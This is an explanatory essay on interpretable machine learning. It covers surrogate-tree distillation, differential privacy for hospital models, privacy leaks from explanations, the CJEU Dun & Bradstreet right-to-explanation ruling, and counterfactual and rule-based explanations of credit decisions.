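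Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, replace the hidden subtrees with small additive models, which are easier to read. Their surrogates also start with a few tests, but each resulting group gets its own additive model. An analyst who can see inside the forest can also copy it exactly. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), an algorithm can turn any random forest into a single tree that makes identical predictions. Even the smallest such tree may be far too large to read.

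### Two teachers, two accounts of house prices

Lu and Lee distilled a tree from each of two black boxes, a random forest and a support vector machine, trained on the Boston housing data. The neighbourhood's social status and the number of rooms featured prominently in both trees. The random forest's tree added air pollution as its third main factor, and the support vector machine's tree added crime.

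Lu and Lee regard both explanations as valid and suggest choosing the one that suits the client. An estate agent could show the forest's tree to a buyer interested in the environment and the other tree to a buyer worried about safety. This would be reasonable if the buyers were asking about the models, but they want to know what affects house prices, and a buyer's interest in crime is no evidence that crime matters more. The trees disagree, as one would expect when many different models fit the same records about equally well. Lu and Lee make a stronger point when they say that a test deserves more confidence if it appears in trees from several teachers.

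The readable tests accounted for 74.5% of the improvement in the forest's tree and only 26.3% in the other tree. Two branches of the second tree contained no real houses. Lu and Lee spread their invented cases evenly across the range of the data, including places with no records. Surrogates built without any data have a more severe form of this problem. Even the forest's tree based one curious finding, that some large houses in poorer areas cost less than smaller houses in richer ones, on about six of the 506 records. Lu and Lee report how many real cases support each branch and warn readers not to trust the nearly empty ones.

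### Which errors pass to the student

Averaging removes errors that point in different directions. It does not remove a systematic error. Suppose the true average outcome for a patient with features x is h(x), and the teacher predicts

f(x) = h(x) + b(x)

where b(x) is the teacher's bias. A student flexible enough to match f exactly ends up with an average squared error of b(x)², however many invented patients it learns from. If the teacher overstates the risk of every smoker by five percentage points, more queries only teach the student the overstatement more precisely. Yamamoto and Wainwright prove a version of this for one family of models, in which the teacher has a fixed bias and learned from a different population. The error of a student that imitates the teacher stays above a constant for any sample size.

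A short tree can't copy everything in the forest, which sometimes helps because it tends to lose an error that affects three unusual patients, though it tends to keep one that affects all smokers. Lu and Lee's distilled tree outperformed the forest it was trained to copy on two of the five test groups of heart-attack patients, and they suggest that it had smoothed out some of the forest's overfitting. A tree loses this protection as it grows, so Zhou and colleagues test whether the forest's predictions within a leaf differ by more than the chance variation expected from training the forest on other records. If they don't, another split would probably copy noise.

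An analyst who has real outcomes can also correct the teacher's bias. In Yamamoto and Wainwright's method, the analyst measures the student's errors against real outcomes instead of the teacher's answers, fits a model of the teacher's type to those errors, uses it to adjust the student's predictions, and repeats. Biehler and colleagues describe a simpler correction for classifiers. Wherever the teacher misclassified a training record, the analyst swaps the teacher's probabilities for the predicted class and the correct class.

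Both corrections make the student describe its teacher less accurately, and neither would have removed the nail infections from the diabetes tree. The forest learned that pattern from real patients, so checking its predictions against those patients' diagnoses would only have confirmed it.

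## Medical records: whether explaining a model protects privacy better than training a new one

A hospital that has trained a neural network on its patients' records may want something that doctors can follow. It could explain the network or train an interpretable model on the same records. Using the records again creates another risk that they will leak, which seems like a good reason to explain the network instead.

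An outsider may be able to use a published model to work out facts from a patient's record, or only that the record was in the training data. The second kind of leak, called membership inference, can still reveal a diagnosis. For example, anyone who learns that a patient's record helped train a model for an HIV clinic also learns that the patient has HIV.

### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy puts a number on this risk. Let A be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D₁ and D₂ be two sets of records that differ by one patient. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

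Pr[ A(D₁) is in S ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[ A(D₂) is in S ] + δ

The hospital would have been almost as likely to publish the same model without any one patient's record. The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger privacy. The number δ, often about one in a million, allows for rare exceptions.

Suppose δ is zero and an outsider starts out thinking that a patient is as likely to be in the training data as not. However clever the outsider is, the published model can raise that confidence to at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε):

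| ε | e^ε | Highest confidence that the patient is in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.22 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 62% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 98% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

The guarantee covers only what a patient's own record adds. If a model shows that smoking raises the risk of a heart attack, an insurer learns something about every smoker, including those who have never visited the hospital. The guarantee also applies to one record at a time, so for a patient with three separately recorded stays, it may weaken from ε to 3ε.

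Hospitals can achieve differential privacy by adding noise. Suppose 40 patients in one leaf of a decision tree have diabetes. One patient can change that count by at most 1, so adding random noise with an average size of 1/ε is enough to protect the count. The average size is one patient when ε is 1 and ten when ε is 0.1. For a neural network, the training software limits how much any one patient's data can change the weights at each step, then adds noise to the step.

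### Why explaining a private network can be free

Two properties of differential privacy support explaining the network. Under composition, the privacy budgets of separate computations on the same records add up. Under post-processing, a computation on a private result uses no additional privacy budget as long as it doesn't use the records again.

Suppose the hospital trained its network with an ε of 1 and released it. If it invents some patients, runs the network on them and fits a tree to the predictions, the bound stays at 1. If it instead trains an interpretable model on the original records, also with an ε of 1, the bound for the two models together is 2, which raises the outsider's highest possible confidence from 73% to 88%.

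The figure of 2 is an upper limit, and the true loss may be smaller. When the noise follows a bell curve, a more exact accounting method replaces ε with a related measure, μ, and combines two releases as √(μ₁² + μ₂²). Two releases with a μ of 1 each then have a combined μ of 1.41 instead of 2.

The argument also assumes that outsiders have access to the network. If the hospital has kept the network and its predictions to itself, it can discard the network and release only the interpretable model, for a total privacy loss of 1. Explaining the network protects privacy better only when the network is already public or will stay in use.

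Finally, the hospital must have trained the network with differential privacy. Otherwise, there is no ε for the explanation to preserve. An explanation computed from the network alone still reveals nothing new to someone who has the network's weights, but it may reveal a great deal to someone who has seen only a few predictions.

### Explanations that go back to the records

Many explanation methods do not meet the condition for post-processing because they use the training records. Patel, Shokri and Zick (2020), in *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy*, call this standard practice. The tree fitted to invented credit card clients showed that realistic cases matter, and Bastani and colleagues' method for the diabetes forest also needs real patients' records.

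Patel and colleagues explain a prediction with a local linear surrogate. For a patient z, they choose the surrogate's weights φ to

minimise the average of α(distance from x to z) × (φ · (x − z) − f(x))²

where x runs over real records, f(x) is the model's answer, and α gives more weight to records similar to z. Each nearby record affects the result, so they add noise to every step of the fitting.

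Privacy loss grows with each explanation. In one experiment on census records, each explanation was allowed a privacy loss of 0.01, so 1,500 of them could reach a total of 15 if the losses were simply added. Patel and colleagues reduce this total by reusing earlier explanations, which are already private. If a new case is close to an old one, their algorithm repeats the old explanation with no further privacy loss. Otherwise it starts fitting from an earlier explanation, which usually takes fewer noisy steps. Most of the privacy loss came from the first hundred or so explanations. After 4,500 explanations, the researchers could answer new requests from the old explanations alone, with some loss of accuracy.

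This worked on nearly 1.5 million census records. The error bound is roughly inversely proportional to the number of records, so a hospital training a model on 404 patients, as in the diabetes study, would need far more noise for the same privacy.

Checking an explanation against real patients also uses their records, but it can use little of the privacy budget. Suppose the hospital tests a surrogate tree on 1,000 patients and counts those for whom it agrees with the network. With a budget of 0.1, the noise in that count averages ten patients, or one percentage point of fidelity. A bank could give its supervisor a fidelity figure in the same way.

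The hospital can also explain the network using records from patients who were not in the training data. No patient is then in both groups, so the hospital doesn't have to add the two privacy budgets together, and each patient is covered by the budget for their own group. The table shows how much this choice matters.

| What the hospital releases | Bound on ε for a patient in the training data |
|---|---|
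| Network (1) and a tree fitted to its answers on invented patients | 1 |
| Network (1) and an explanation that uses the training records (0.5) | 1.5 |
| Network (1) and an explanation that uses other patients' records (0.5) | 1 |
| Network (1) and an interpretable model trained on the same records (1) | 2 |
| Interpretable model (1) only | 1 |
| Network trained without differential privacy, with or without an explanation | None |

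An I-Net would also keep the bound at 1, because it needs the network's weights but no patient records.

### What explanations have leaked

These bounds describe the worst case. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) tests what ordinary explanations leak in practice. The researchers trained networks without differential privacy and tried to tell which records had been in the training data. Half of the tested records had been, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

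They mainly studied gradients, which show how much a small change in each fact would change the prediction. Training tends to make a network confident about the records it learns from, so small changes to those records often have little effect. Two of their datasets came from hospitals:

| | Texas hospital stays | Diabetic patients |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Predict the main procedure | Predict readmission within 30 days |
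| Facts per record | 6,170 | 127 |
| Accuracy on training records | 98% | 64% |
| Accuracy on new records | 52% | 61% |
| Inferring membership from gradients | Better than guessing | No better than guessing |

The Texas network had partly memorised its training records, since its accuracy was 98% on those records but only 52% on new ones. The diabetes network had not, and its gradients didn't reveal whose records it was trained on. A hospital can therefore learn something about its privacy risk by comparing a network's accuracy on patients in the training data with its accuracy on new patients, although a small gap doesn't guarantee privacy.

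The network's predictions also revealed whether a record was in the Texas training data. When the researchers already knew the network's error on each record, the explanation did not help them identify which records were used in training. An outsider who knows a patient's true outcome and can see the full prediction may therefore learn little more from the explanation.

Shokri and colleagues found no leak from LIME's local surrogates, though they tested the method on only 1,000 training records at a time. They suspect LIME leaks little because it tests the network on unrealistic records, like the impossible borrowers in the FICO study, and the network's behaviour on such records has little to do with its training data. They consider this a flaw in the explanation.

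The clearest leak came from explanations that show real training cases. A doctor might want to see the five past patients who most influenced a prediction, but those five could include the patient in question. Shokri and colleagues tested this with logistic regression models trained on 2,000 of the diabetic patients. When they requested an explanation of the prediction for a patient in the training set, that patient was among the five examples 63% of the time. For children aged ten or under, this happened every time. These children made up only 0.2% of the data, about four per training set, so the exact figure is uncertain, but unusual patients do tend to have more influence on a model.

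Logistic regression is a simple, interpretable model, and gradients had revealed nothing about the same kind of records. The type of explanation can matter more for privacy than the complexity of the model.

Later studies have found more kinds of leak. *DeepLeak* (2026) reports in its review of earlier work that membership can also leak from explanations of a whole model, and that outsiders have inferred sensitive facts such as race and gender from explanations of individual records. Researchers have also used Shapley values to reconstruct private inputs submitted to a model. That last risk affects the new patient whose case the hospital is explaining, and differential privacy for the training data does not prevent it.

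### What trees and rule lists have leaked

An interpretable model's structure can reveal information about the patients it was trained on. Suppose a published decision tree has a leaf for women over 70 with high blood pressure and no previous admissions, and the leaf is labelled with a count of two training patients. A reader then knows these four facts about both patients, though not their names.

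Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Dataset Reconstruction from Interpretable Models*, measure how much uncertainty about the training data remains once someone has seen the model. In its simplest form, the measure is

remaining uncertainty = average of H(fact after seeing the model) / H(fact before)

The average covers every fact in every record. H is the entropy, which is log₂ n for n equally likely values. If a hospital records age in six bands and a leaf narrows a patient's age to two of them, the entropy falls from 2.58 to 1, so 39% of the uncertainty remains.

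Ferry and colleagues trained trees and rule lists on American census data and on the COMPAS records from Florida, and found that the models leaked more about some people than others. One set of rule lists for the census data, with at most ten rules each, removed only 5% of the uncertainty about the least exposed people but more than 40% about the most exposed. In a tree, people in the deepest leaves tend to be more exposed because a reader learns the results of more tests on their data.

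These percentages probably overstate what an outsider would learn from the model, because the calculation treats every value of a fact as equally likely beforehand. Anyone with a rough idea of the population would start with less uncertainty. The calculation also assumes that the model includes the number of training records behind each leaf or rule, which a hospital could leave out.

A tree fitted to a network's answers on invented patients has a privacy advantage because its leaf counts don't describe real people. It loses that advantage if the hospital reports how many real cases support each branch, as Lu and Lee sensibly advise.

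How a hospital trains the tree also affects how much it leaks about patients. Ferry and colleagues compared standard algorithms, which choose one test at a time, with slower ones that find the most accurate model of a given size. At the same accuracy, the optimal models leaked less because the standard ones often included unnecessary tests.

These results cannot show whether explanations or interpretable models protect privacy better, because Shokri and colleagues measured how well they could identify training records, while Ferry and colleagues measured how much the model narrowed down what the records contain. Both found that some people were much more exposed than others, so a hospital that checks only average exposure may miss the patients most at risk.

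### Training a private interpretable model

The hospital could also train its interpretable model with differential privacy. Harder, Bauer and Park did so in *Interpretable and Differentially Private Predictions* (2019), using 100,140 records from a hospital in Henan, China. Each record held 62 facts, mostly blood, urine and liver test results, and the model was trained to sort patients into four groups by whether they had conditions such as diabetes and hypertension.

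Their model has two linear formulas for each group. It computes both scores for a patient and combines them, giving more weight to the higher score. A doctor can read the formulas to see which test results count towards each group, but this takes longer than reading a points score because there are eight formulas with 62 weights each.

Harder and colleagues considered approximating an existing network but decided to train a model from scratch. To make the approximation private, they would have had to know how much one patient's data could change the network, and nobody can calculate that exactly for a deep network. A hospital that trained its network without differential privacy faces the same difficulty.

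The table compares their results with those of private neural networks that Patel and colleagues trained on film reviews and photographs of faces.

| Model and data | Accuracy without privacy | Accuracy with privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear formulas, hospital records | 82.8% | 82.0% at ε ≈ 1.5; 79.8% at ε ≈ 0.2 |
| Neural network, film reviews | 83.6% | 81% at ε = 10; 74% at ε = 2; 52% at ε = 0.5 |
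| Neural network, faces | 84.3% | 80% at ε = 10; 62% at ε = 2; 51% at ε = 0.5 |

An ordinary neural network reached 84% on the hospital records, so the private model with an ε of about 1.5 was only two points less accurate. The film-review network lost far more accuracy, and at an ε of 0.5 it did little better than chance. But the tasks differ too much for the table to show that interpretable models lose less accuracy to noise. On handwritten digits, where a direct comparison is possible, the linear formulas reached 94.2% at an ε of 2 and private neural networks about 95%.

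Additive models provide better evidence. *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (Nori, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) describes one that uses very little of its privacy budget to choose its structure. The training software takes one fact at a time, such as age, splits its range at random and measures the model's average error in each part. It then adjusts the curve for that fact and moves on to the next. The order of the facts and the random splits don't depend on patients' data, so the software only needs to add noise to the errors after a first step that sorts each fact into ranges.

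One of the datasets covered 14,199 real patients, with 46 facts about each. Going through all the facts 300 times takes 13,800 noisy steps. Under the more exact accounting for bell-curve noise, the total privacy loss is √13,800, or about 117, times the loss from one step. If the losses simply added up, the total would be 13,800 times the loss from one step.

Nori and colleagues measured accuracy by the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random person who had the outcome than to a random person who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5. Across four datasets, including the patient records, an ε of 0.5 lowered the score by at most 0.05. At an ε of 4, the private additive models averaged 0.88, compared with 0.62 for private boosted trees and 0.56 for private logistic regression.

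The additive models won every comparison with privacy protection, although ordinary boosted trees had beaten them in more than half of the experiments without it. The researchers were testing their own method, and 0.56 is a suspiciously poor score for logistic regression, given how well Harder and colleagues' linear formulas did on hospital records. Even so, the small drop in score from the non-private additive model to the private one doesn't depend on how good the other models were.

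These results weaken the argument that releasing a second model doubles the bound on privacy loss, which assumes both models have the same privacy budget. Suppose a network needs an ε of 10 to be accurate enough, while an additive model needs only 0.5. Explaining the network leaves the bound at 10, while releasing only the additive model lowers it to 0.5. If the network is already public, adding the additive model raises the total only to 10.5.

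Post-processing helps the interpretable model too. If noise has put an implausible dip in the curve for age, a doctor can smooth it out without weakening privacy, as long as the doctor relies on medical knowledge and doesn't look at the training records. Nobody can repair a neural network's weights by hand in this way.

Strong privacy makes both routes less informative. When Harder and colleagues reduced ε below 0.1, their formulas spread importance over many more test results and became harder to read. Patel and colleagues explained why their private networks had misclassified a face as happy. At an ε of 10, the explanation highlighted the area around the lips, but at 0.5 the important pixels seemed randomly scattered. That explanation may be accurate, since the network's predictions were close to random guesses.

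### Small datasets and large budgets

A privacy guarantee can also be weaker than it sounds. In *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests*, Gorgé, Ferry and colleagues (2025) trained differentially private random forests on the census data, the COMPAS records and the Taiwanese credit card clients, with values of ε from 0.1 to 30, and then tried to reconstruct the training records. Every forest that predicted better than always giving the same answer leaked some of its training data.

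This is consistent with the mathematics. At an ε of 30, the guarantee allows a probability to change by a factor of about ten trillion, which is hardly a limit. The forests also learned from only 100 people each, and noise that hides one person among 100 can easily hide the pattern too. Harder and colleagues had about a thousand times as many records, which helps explain how their model could be both private and accurate.

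The experiment also suggests why a simple model may need less noise. In these forests, every tree uses the same records, so the trees share the privacy budget. With 30 trees and a total ε of 1, the noise in each leaf count averages about 30 people, nearly a third of the training set. A single tree with the same budget would need noise averaging about one person, though it might predict less well than a forest without noise.

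### Training across several hospitals

A hospital with too few patients to train a model alone could join others in federated training. A coordinator sends the current model to every hospital, and each one uses its own patients' records to calculate adjustments and sends them back. The coordinator combines the adjustments, and the process repeats. The records never leave the hospitals, so the hospitals can train an interpretable model even if they aren't allowed to pool their data.

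The adjustments the hospitals send depend on their records, so they can reveal patient data even when the records stay in place. Ferry and colleagues cite research in which a coordinating server recovered parts of the participants' data from such adjustments. The hospitals can add noise to the adjustments before sending them. If no patient has attended more than one hospital, the hospitals' privacy budgets are not summed, so an ε of 1 at each hospital gives every patient a bound of 1.

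Nori and colleagues' additive model looks well suited to training across hospitals without pooling their records, since each step needs only totals that the hospitals could calculate separately. If ten hospitals of equal size each add the same amount of noise to their totals, some of the noise cancels out, so the average over all ten is about 3.2 times as precise as one hospital's own. If the hospitals could pool their records and add the noise only once, the average would be about 3.2 times more precise again.

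Federated training weakens the claim that when records are private, the only option is to explain an existing model. It doesn't favour interpretable models in particular, because hospitals can train a neural network this way too.

### Whether the hospital may use the records again

European data protection law requires a legal basis for using personal data, sets extra conditions for health data, and restricts uses that are incompatible with the original purpose. A hospital that collected records for treatment would therefore have to check whether it may train a model on them, even if it adds enough noise to achieve a small ε.

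The hospital uses the records again whether it trains a second model on them or computes an explanation from them. The legal case for explaining is therefore strongest when the hospital can produce the explanation using only the network and invented patient data.

Even then, the network itself may contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, advised in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract that data from it, directly or by querying it. Differential privacy can help a hospital show this. The Board also warned that unlawful training may affect whether an organisation can lawfully use the model later, so a hospital that had no right to train its network cannot fix that by explaining the network.

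## A refused phone contract in Austria: explaining the decision that was made

A hospital can explain its network or replace it, but someone whom a model has already turned down wants to know about that model. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had found her credit standing too poor. The woman, known in court papers as CK, spent more than five years trying to find out why. Her case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which tells national courts how to interpret EU law.

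### The refusal and the company's reply

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to give CK this information. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it didn't have to disclose more than it already had. It had told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic facts about her "equal weighting". In October 2019, an Austrian court ruled that CK could not tell from this how the company had reached the score.

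The company sent her nothing further. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided the company had already done enough, so CK sued again. The court appointed an expert, who said CK needed at least the personal data used, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said the company should also list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

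The court also noticed a contradiction between the score the company had sent CK, which showed very good credit standing, and the assessment behind the refusal, which had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The company seemed to have described a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal.

### Why a new model could not answer her

An analyst could fit a short decision tree to the payment records of phone customers. If the tree predicted that CK would pay her bills, she would have some evidence that the refusal was a mistake. But the tree played no part in the refusal, so she still wouldn't know whether Dun & Bradstreet had rated her lower because of her address, her age or a wrong entry in her file. The "equal weighting" account couldn't explain the refusal either, because CK was creditworthy according to that account.

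Dun & Bradstreet could switch to an interpretable model for future customers, within the legal limits on reusing personal data. That would make later refusals easier to explain, but not CK's. The company's existing model may not be complicated. The expert's list, with a value for each factor and ranges that share a value, seems to describe a points score. If so, the model was a black box only because the company kept it secret, as may be true of COMPAS, and CK needed information about it more than a simpler substitute.

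### What the Court requires

Lawyers had long disagreed about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. The phrase appears only in its preamble, which is less binding than its articles. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) wrote that no legally binding right existed. In February 2025 the CJEU held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation", because they cannot contest an automated decision without understanding the reasons for it.

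The company must explain the procedure and principles that it actually applied to the person's data. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the case, adds that they must also be able to understand how the company used them. The explanation must be concise and easy to follow, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. Having a complicated model does not exempt a company from this duty. The judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how far the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. If that court confirms that the two assessments of CK differed, Dun & Bradstreet must explain the difference.

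A company may object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data. It must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, but the CJEU ruled that a country cannot decide the matter in advance. The procedure lets someone outside the company compare the explanation with the model, provided they have the expertise, and the Vienna court needed an expert even to work out what to ask for.

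The CJEU only interprets the law and leaves the outcome to the national court, so its judgment doesn't reveal why CK got a bad assessment. It makes clear that the duty to explain can fall on the company that calculated the score, even though the phone operator refused the contract. As the privacy campaign group noyb explains, the CJEU had already ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company relies on it decisively.

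Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has since limited the right to cases where an automated decision with significant effects was actually made. Someone who is only curious about their score may therefore have no claim to this kind of explanation. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* reports another limit from June 2026, when the same court decided that the general economic statistics a credit agency feeds into its formula are not in themselves personal data, and overturned an order to hand them over.

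### Similar duties in American law and the EU's AI Act

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, in letters called adverse-action notices. Zhong and colleagues quote Rohit Chopra, who as head of the federal consumer finance regulator said in 2022 that the right to these reasons "is not diminished simply because a company uses a complex algorithm". Congress set this duty in law, so it doesn't depend on the regulator's current policy. It applies whether a person or a computer refused the credit, while the GDPR right covers many kinds of decision but only fully automated ones.

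Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also lets people affected by a decision based on a high-risk AI system's output ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Most credit scoring of individuals counts as high-risk. The right would apply even if an employee made the refusal after looking at a score.

As of October 2026, applicants probably can't rely on Article 86, so someone in CK's position would still use the GDPR. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had moved the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk category, though lawyers might dispute whether the delay formally covers it.

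### Finding the nearest input with a different outcome

A counterfactual explanation is a statement of how different data would have changed a result. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who earns £30,000 and learns that the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned £45,000. They argue that such explanations can help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time, without anyone having to explain how the model works internally.

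Training a model keeps the data fixed and adjusts the weights. The search for a counterfactual keeps the weights fixed and adjusts one person's data. Let x be the person's real data, x′ an altered version, f the model and y′ the output that the person wanted:

choose x′ to minimise λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part is a penalty for missing the wanted output, and d is the distance between the real data and the altered data. The software raises λ, which controls the size of the penalty, until the output is close enough to y′. The search can get stuck on a poor answer, so the software also repeats it from several random starting points. Wachter and colleagues recommend this distance:

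d(x, x′) = sum over all facts k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical gap between people's values for fact k and the median value. Dividing by it puts pounds and years on a comparable scale. Measuring distance this way also tends to produce answers that change only a few facts, which makes them easier to read.

The choice of distance matters a lot. In one experiment, a neural network predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, college grades and entrance exam scores. The researchers asked what would have given each student an average prediction. For a student with a college grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, a plain squared distance produced an absurd grade average of 8.4 and an exam score of 20.6. The recommended distance left the grade average unchanged and raised the exam score to 34.9.

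For both black students among the five examples, the search raised the exam score and changed the student's race to white. This is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

### A loan refusal worked through

Suppose a lender's secret model gives an applicant one point for every £1,000 of income and three for every year in their current job. It subtracts two points for every £1,000 of debt and six for living in a certain district. The lender approves anyone with at least 15 points. One applicant earns £30,000, owes £9,000, has been in her job for a year and lives in the district:

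30 + 3 − 18 − 6 = 9

She needs six more points. Suppose the median absolute deviation is £8,000 for income, £2,000 for debt and two years for time in a job. Each of these changes would be just enough:

| Change | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income rises from £30,000 to £36,000 | 15 | 0.75 |
| Time in job rises from one year to three | 15 | 1.0 |
| Debt falls from £9,000 to £6,000 | 15 | 1.5 |
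| Home is outside the district | 15 | Undefined |

The last distance is undefined because the formula divides by the median absolute deviation, which is zero for this yes-or-no fact since most applicants live outside the district. The lender must measure that change another way or leave it out.

The lender tells the applicant that it would have approved her loan if her income had been £36,000. This is true, and it may be useful, because if she does earn £36,000, she knows at once that the lender has the wrong figure and refused her because of it. The man who found an error in his COMPAS form needed a statement like this.

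But the letter doesn't mention the district. Someone with the same income, debt and job history who lived across the boundary would have got the loan, and the applicant might well want to contest that. She also doesn't learn that she could have qualified by paying off £3,000 of debt, which might be easier for her than raising her income by £6,000 a year.

The letter's explanation holds only if everything else stays the same. If she gets her pay rise by moving to a new employer, her time in the job falls to zero. Her score is then 36 + 0 − 18 − 6 = 12, and the lender refuses her again. Wachter and colleagues accept that their method does not account for such links between facts. They think companies would find it extremely hard to build accurate causal models and explain them to the public, and suggest instead giving people several counterfactuals, including some that combine changes, such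 as a higher income with a new career. For this applicant, all four rows of the table would be far more informative than the nearest one alone.

### When the company chooses the explanation

The lender would rather send a letter that the applicant can't use against it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes adversarial situations like this from cooperative ones, such as engineers looking for faults in their own model. The engineers want the most revealing explanation they can get, but a company in a dispute has a reason to choose one that nobody can contest.

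The loan example shows how much freedom the company has. If the lender measures distance using a group of people whose debts vary more, with a median absolute deviation of £5,000, the debt change has a distance of 0.6 and becomes the nearest. The letter will then be about debt instead of income. Both versions are equally true, and neither includes the district.

Bordt and colleagues find the same freedom in widely used explanation methods. They applied four of them to one person's prediction from a model trained on census data with 12 features, and the results looked entirely different. One method gave much of the credit to the first feature, while another ranked the ninth as most important. They argue that a complicated function generally has no single true reason for its output, so an outsider can't show that the company picked the wrong explanation.

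A regulator could prescribe the method and the comparison group, but the company would still control the model. Bordt and colleagues show that the exact shape of the boundary between approval and refusal also affects the explanation, so the company could still make its explanations look harmless.

They conclude that explanations of this kind cannot do what the law requires of them in a dispute. They say that a society unwilling to leave the company any discretion has to forbid the black box and require an interpretable or otherwise constrained model.

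The argument is stronger against lists of important features than against counterfactuals, because anyone who can run the lender's model can check a counterfactual, such as whether £36,000 would have been enough. Bordt and colleagues answer that an examiner with that access would do better to test the decisions directly. For instance, an examiner could change the district for 1,000 applicants and count how many refusals became approvals. This is a better way to discover discrimination, and Wachter and colleagues also recommend large statistical studies for this. But a statistical study doesn't give one applicant the reasons for her own refusal, which is what CK asked for.

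### How much one explanation reveals about a model

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) argue mathematically against explaining complicated models one decision at a time in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. Two of them also worked on the 2022 paper, so this is not an independent second opinion, but readers can check the proofs.

Let F be the set of models that the lender might be using, as far as the applicant knows. Her own result rules out some of them, and the explanation may rule out more:

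- **After the result:** A = all models g in F for which g(x) = f(x)
- **After the explanation:** B = all models in A that would have the same explanation at x

The explanation is informative if Rad(B) < Rad(A), where Rad is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the functions in a set can match random labels. More flexible sets can match them better, so an explanation that rules out a few models but leaves an equally flexible set isn't informative.

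By this definition, a counterfactual is uninformative if the applicant knows only that the model is a differentiable function (one with a well-defined slope everywhere). The letter would not rule out a model that approves her at £36,000 and refuses her at £37,000. The counterfactual becomes informative if there is a known limit on how fast the model's output can change. Shapley values are uninformative if she knows only that the model is a decision tree of some size, but become informative if the tree is known to be shallow. The company can also help by guaranteeing that an explanation holds for a whole region around the applicant's data.

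Günther and colleagues conclude that, without such assurances, popular explanation methods reveal nothing tangible about a complicated model, and they doubt that the methods could satisfy Article 86 in their current form. But their definition concerns the whole model. An applicant who learns that £36,000 would have been enough has learned something about her own refusal, which she can use to correct a mistake in her file. Using it to plan is harder, because she also needs to know that £37,000 would be enough. A lender could promise this if its model never lowered a score when income rose. The Duke team built the same kind of guarantee into its FICO model for several facts about the applicant.

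### A secret model made of rules

A company could also make its decisions with an interpretable model and keep the model secret. Zhong and colleagues think lenders avoid interpretable models partly because honest explanations would help competitors copy the models. Their solution, Faithful Defense, is for models that are sets of rules and refuse anyone who meets all the conditions of at least one.

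When the model refuses somebody, the software takes a rule that the person met and adds a few more conditions that are also true of them, up to three in the main experiments. It selects these to

minimise the number of past applicants who meet the rule and all the added conditions

A competitor learns less from an explanation that covers fewer people, so a 19-year-old refused for low income could get an explanation that mentions age. If an earlier explanation already fits a new applicant, the software repeats it and reveals nothing more. The fastest version usually takes less than a tenth of a second.

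The researchers tested the method on FICO's records, 1,000 German credit records, and 480 loan applications. A simulated competitor submitted 2,000 invented applicants, then trained a copy of the model on the answers and explanations. On the two larger datasets, the copies usually matched the secret model less closely when the explanations added conditions to the plain rule. Sometimes the competitor did hardly better than with no explanations. The benefit was less clear on the loan applications.

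The rule sets were about as accurate as the black boxes. The table shows the percentage of test cases that each model classified correctly.

| Data | Rule set | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 71.3 | 72.5 | 73.0 |
| German credit | 75.5 | 76.5 | 75.5 |
| Loan applications | 84.4 | 80.2 | 83.3 |

The loan test set had only 96 people, so the rule set's lead over the random forest was four people. On FICO's records, the rule set did little better than the single rule had done in the 2023 retest, which used a different split of the data.

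These explanations never covered anyone the model approved, but LIME's did. As rules for FICO's applicants, LIME's explanations had a false positive rate of 19.8%, so following them would have meant refusing about a fifth of the people the model approved.

Zhong and colleagues present their method as a way to meet legal duties to explain, but it may not satisfy the CJEU. The Court wants people to understand which of their data the company used. Faithful Defense mixes the conditions that led to the refusal with others that did not, without revealing which are which. Zhong and colleagues reply that the lender could have split its rule by age and obtained a model that makes the same decisions. However, the CJEU asks about the procedure that the company actually applied.

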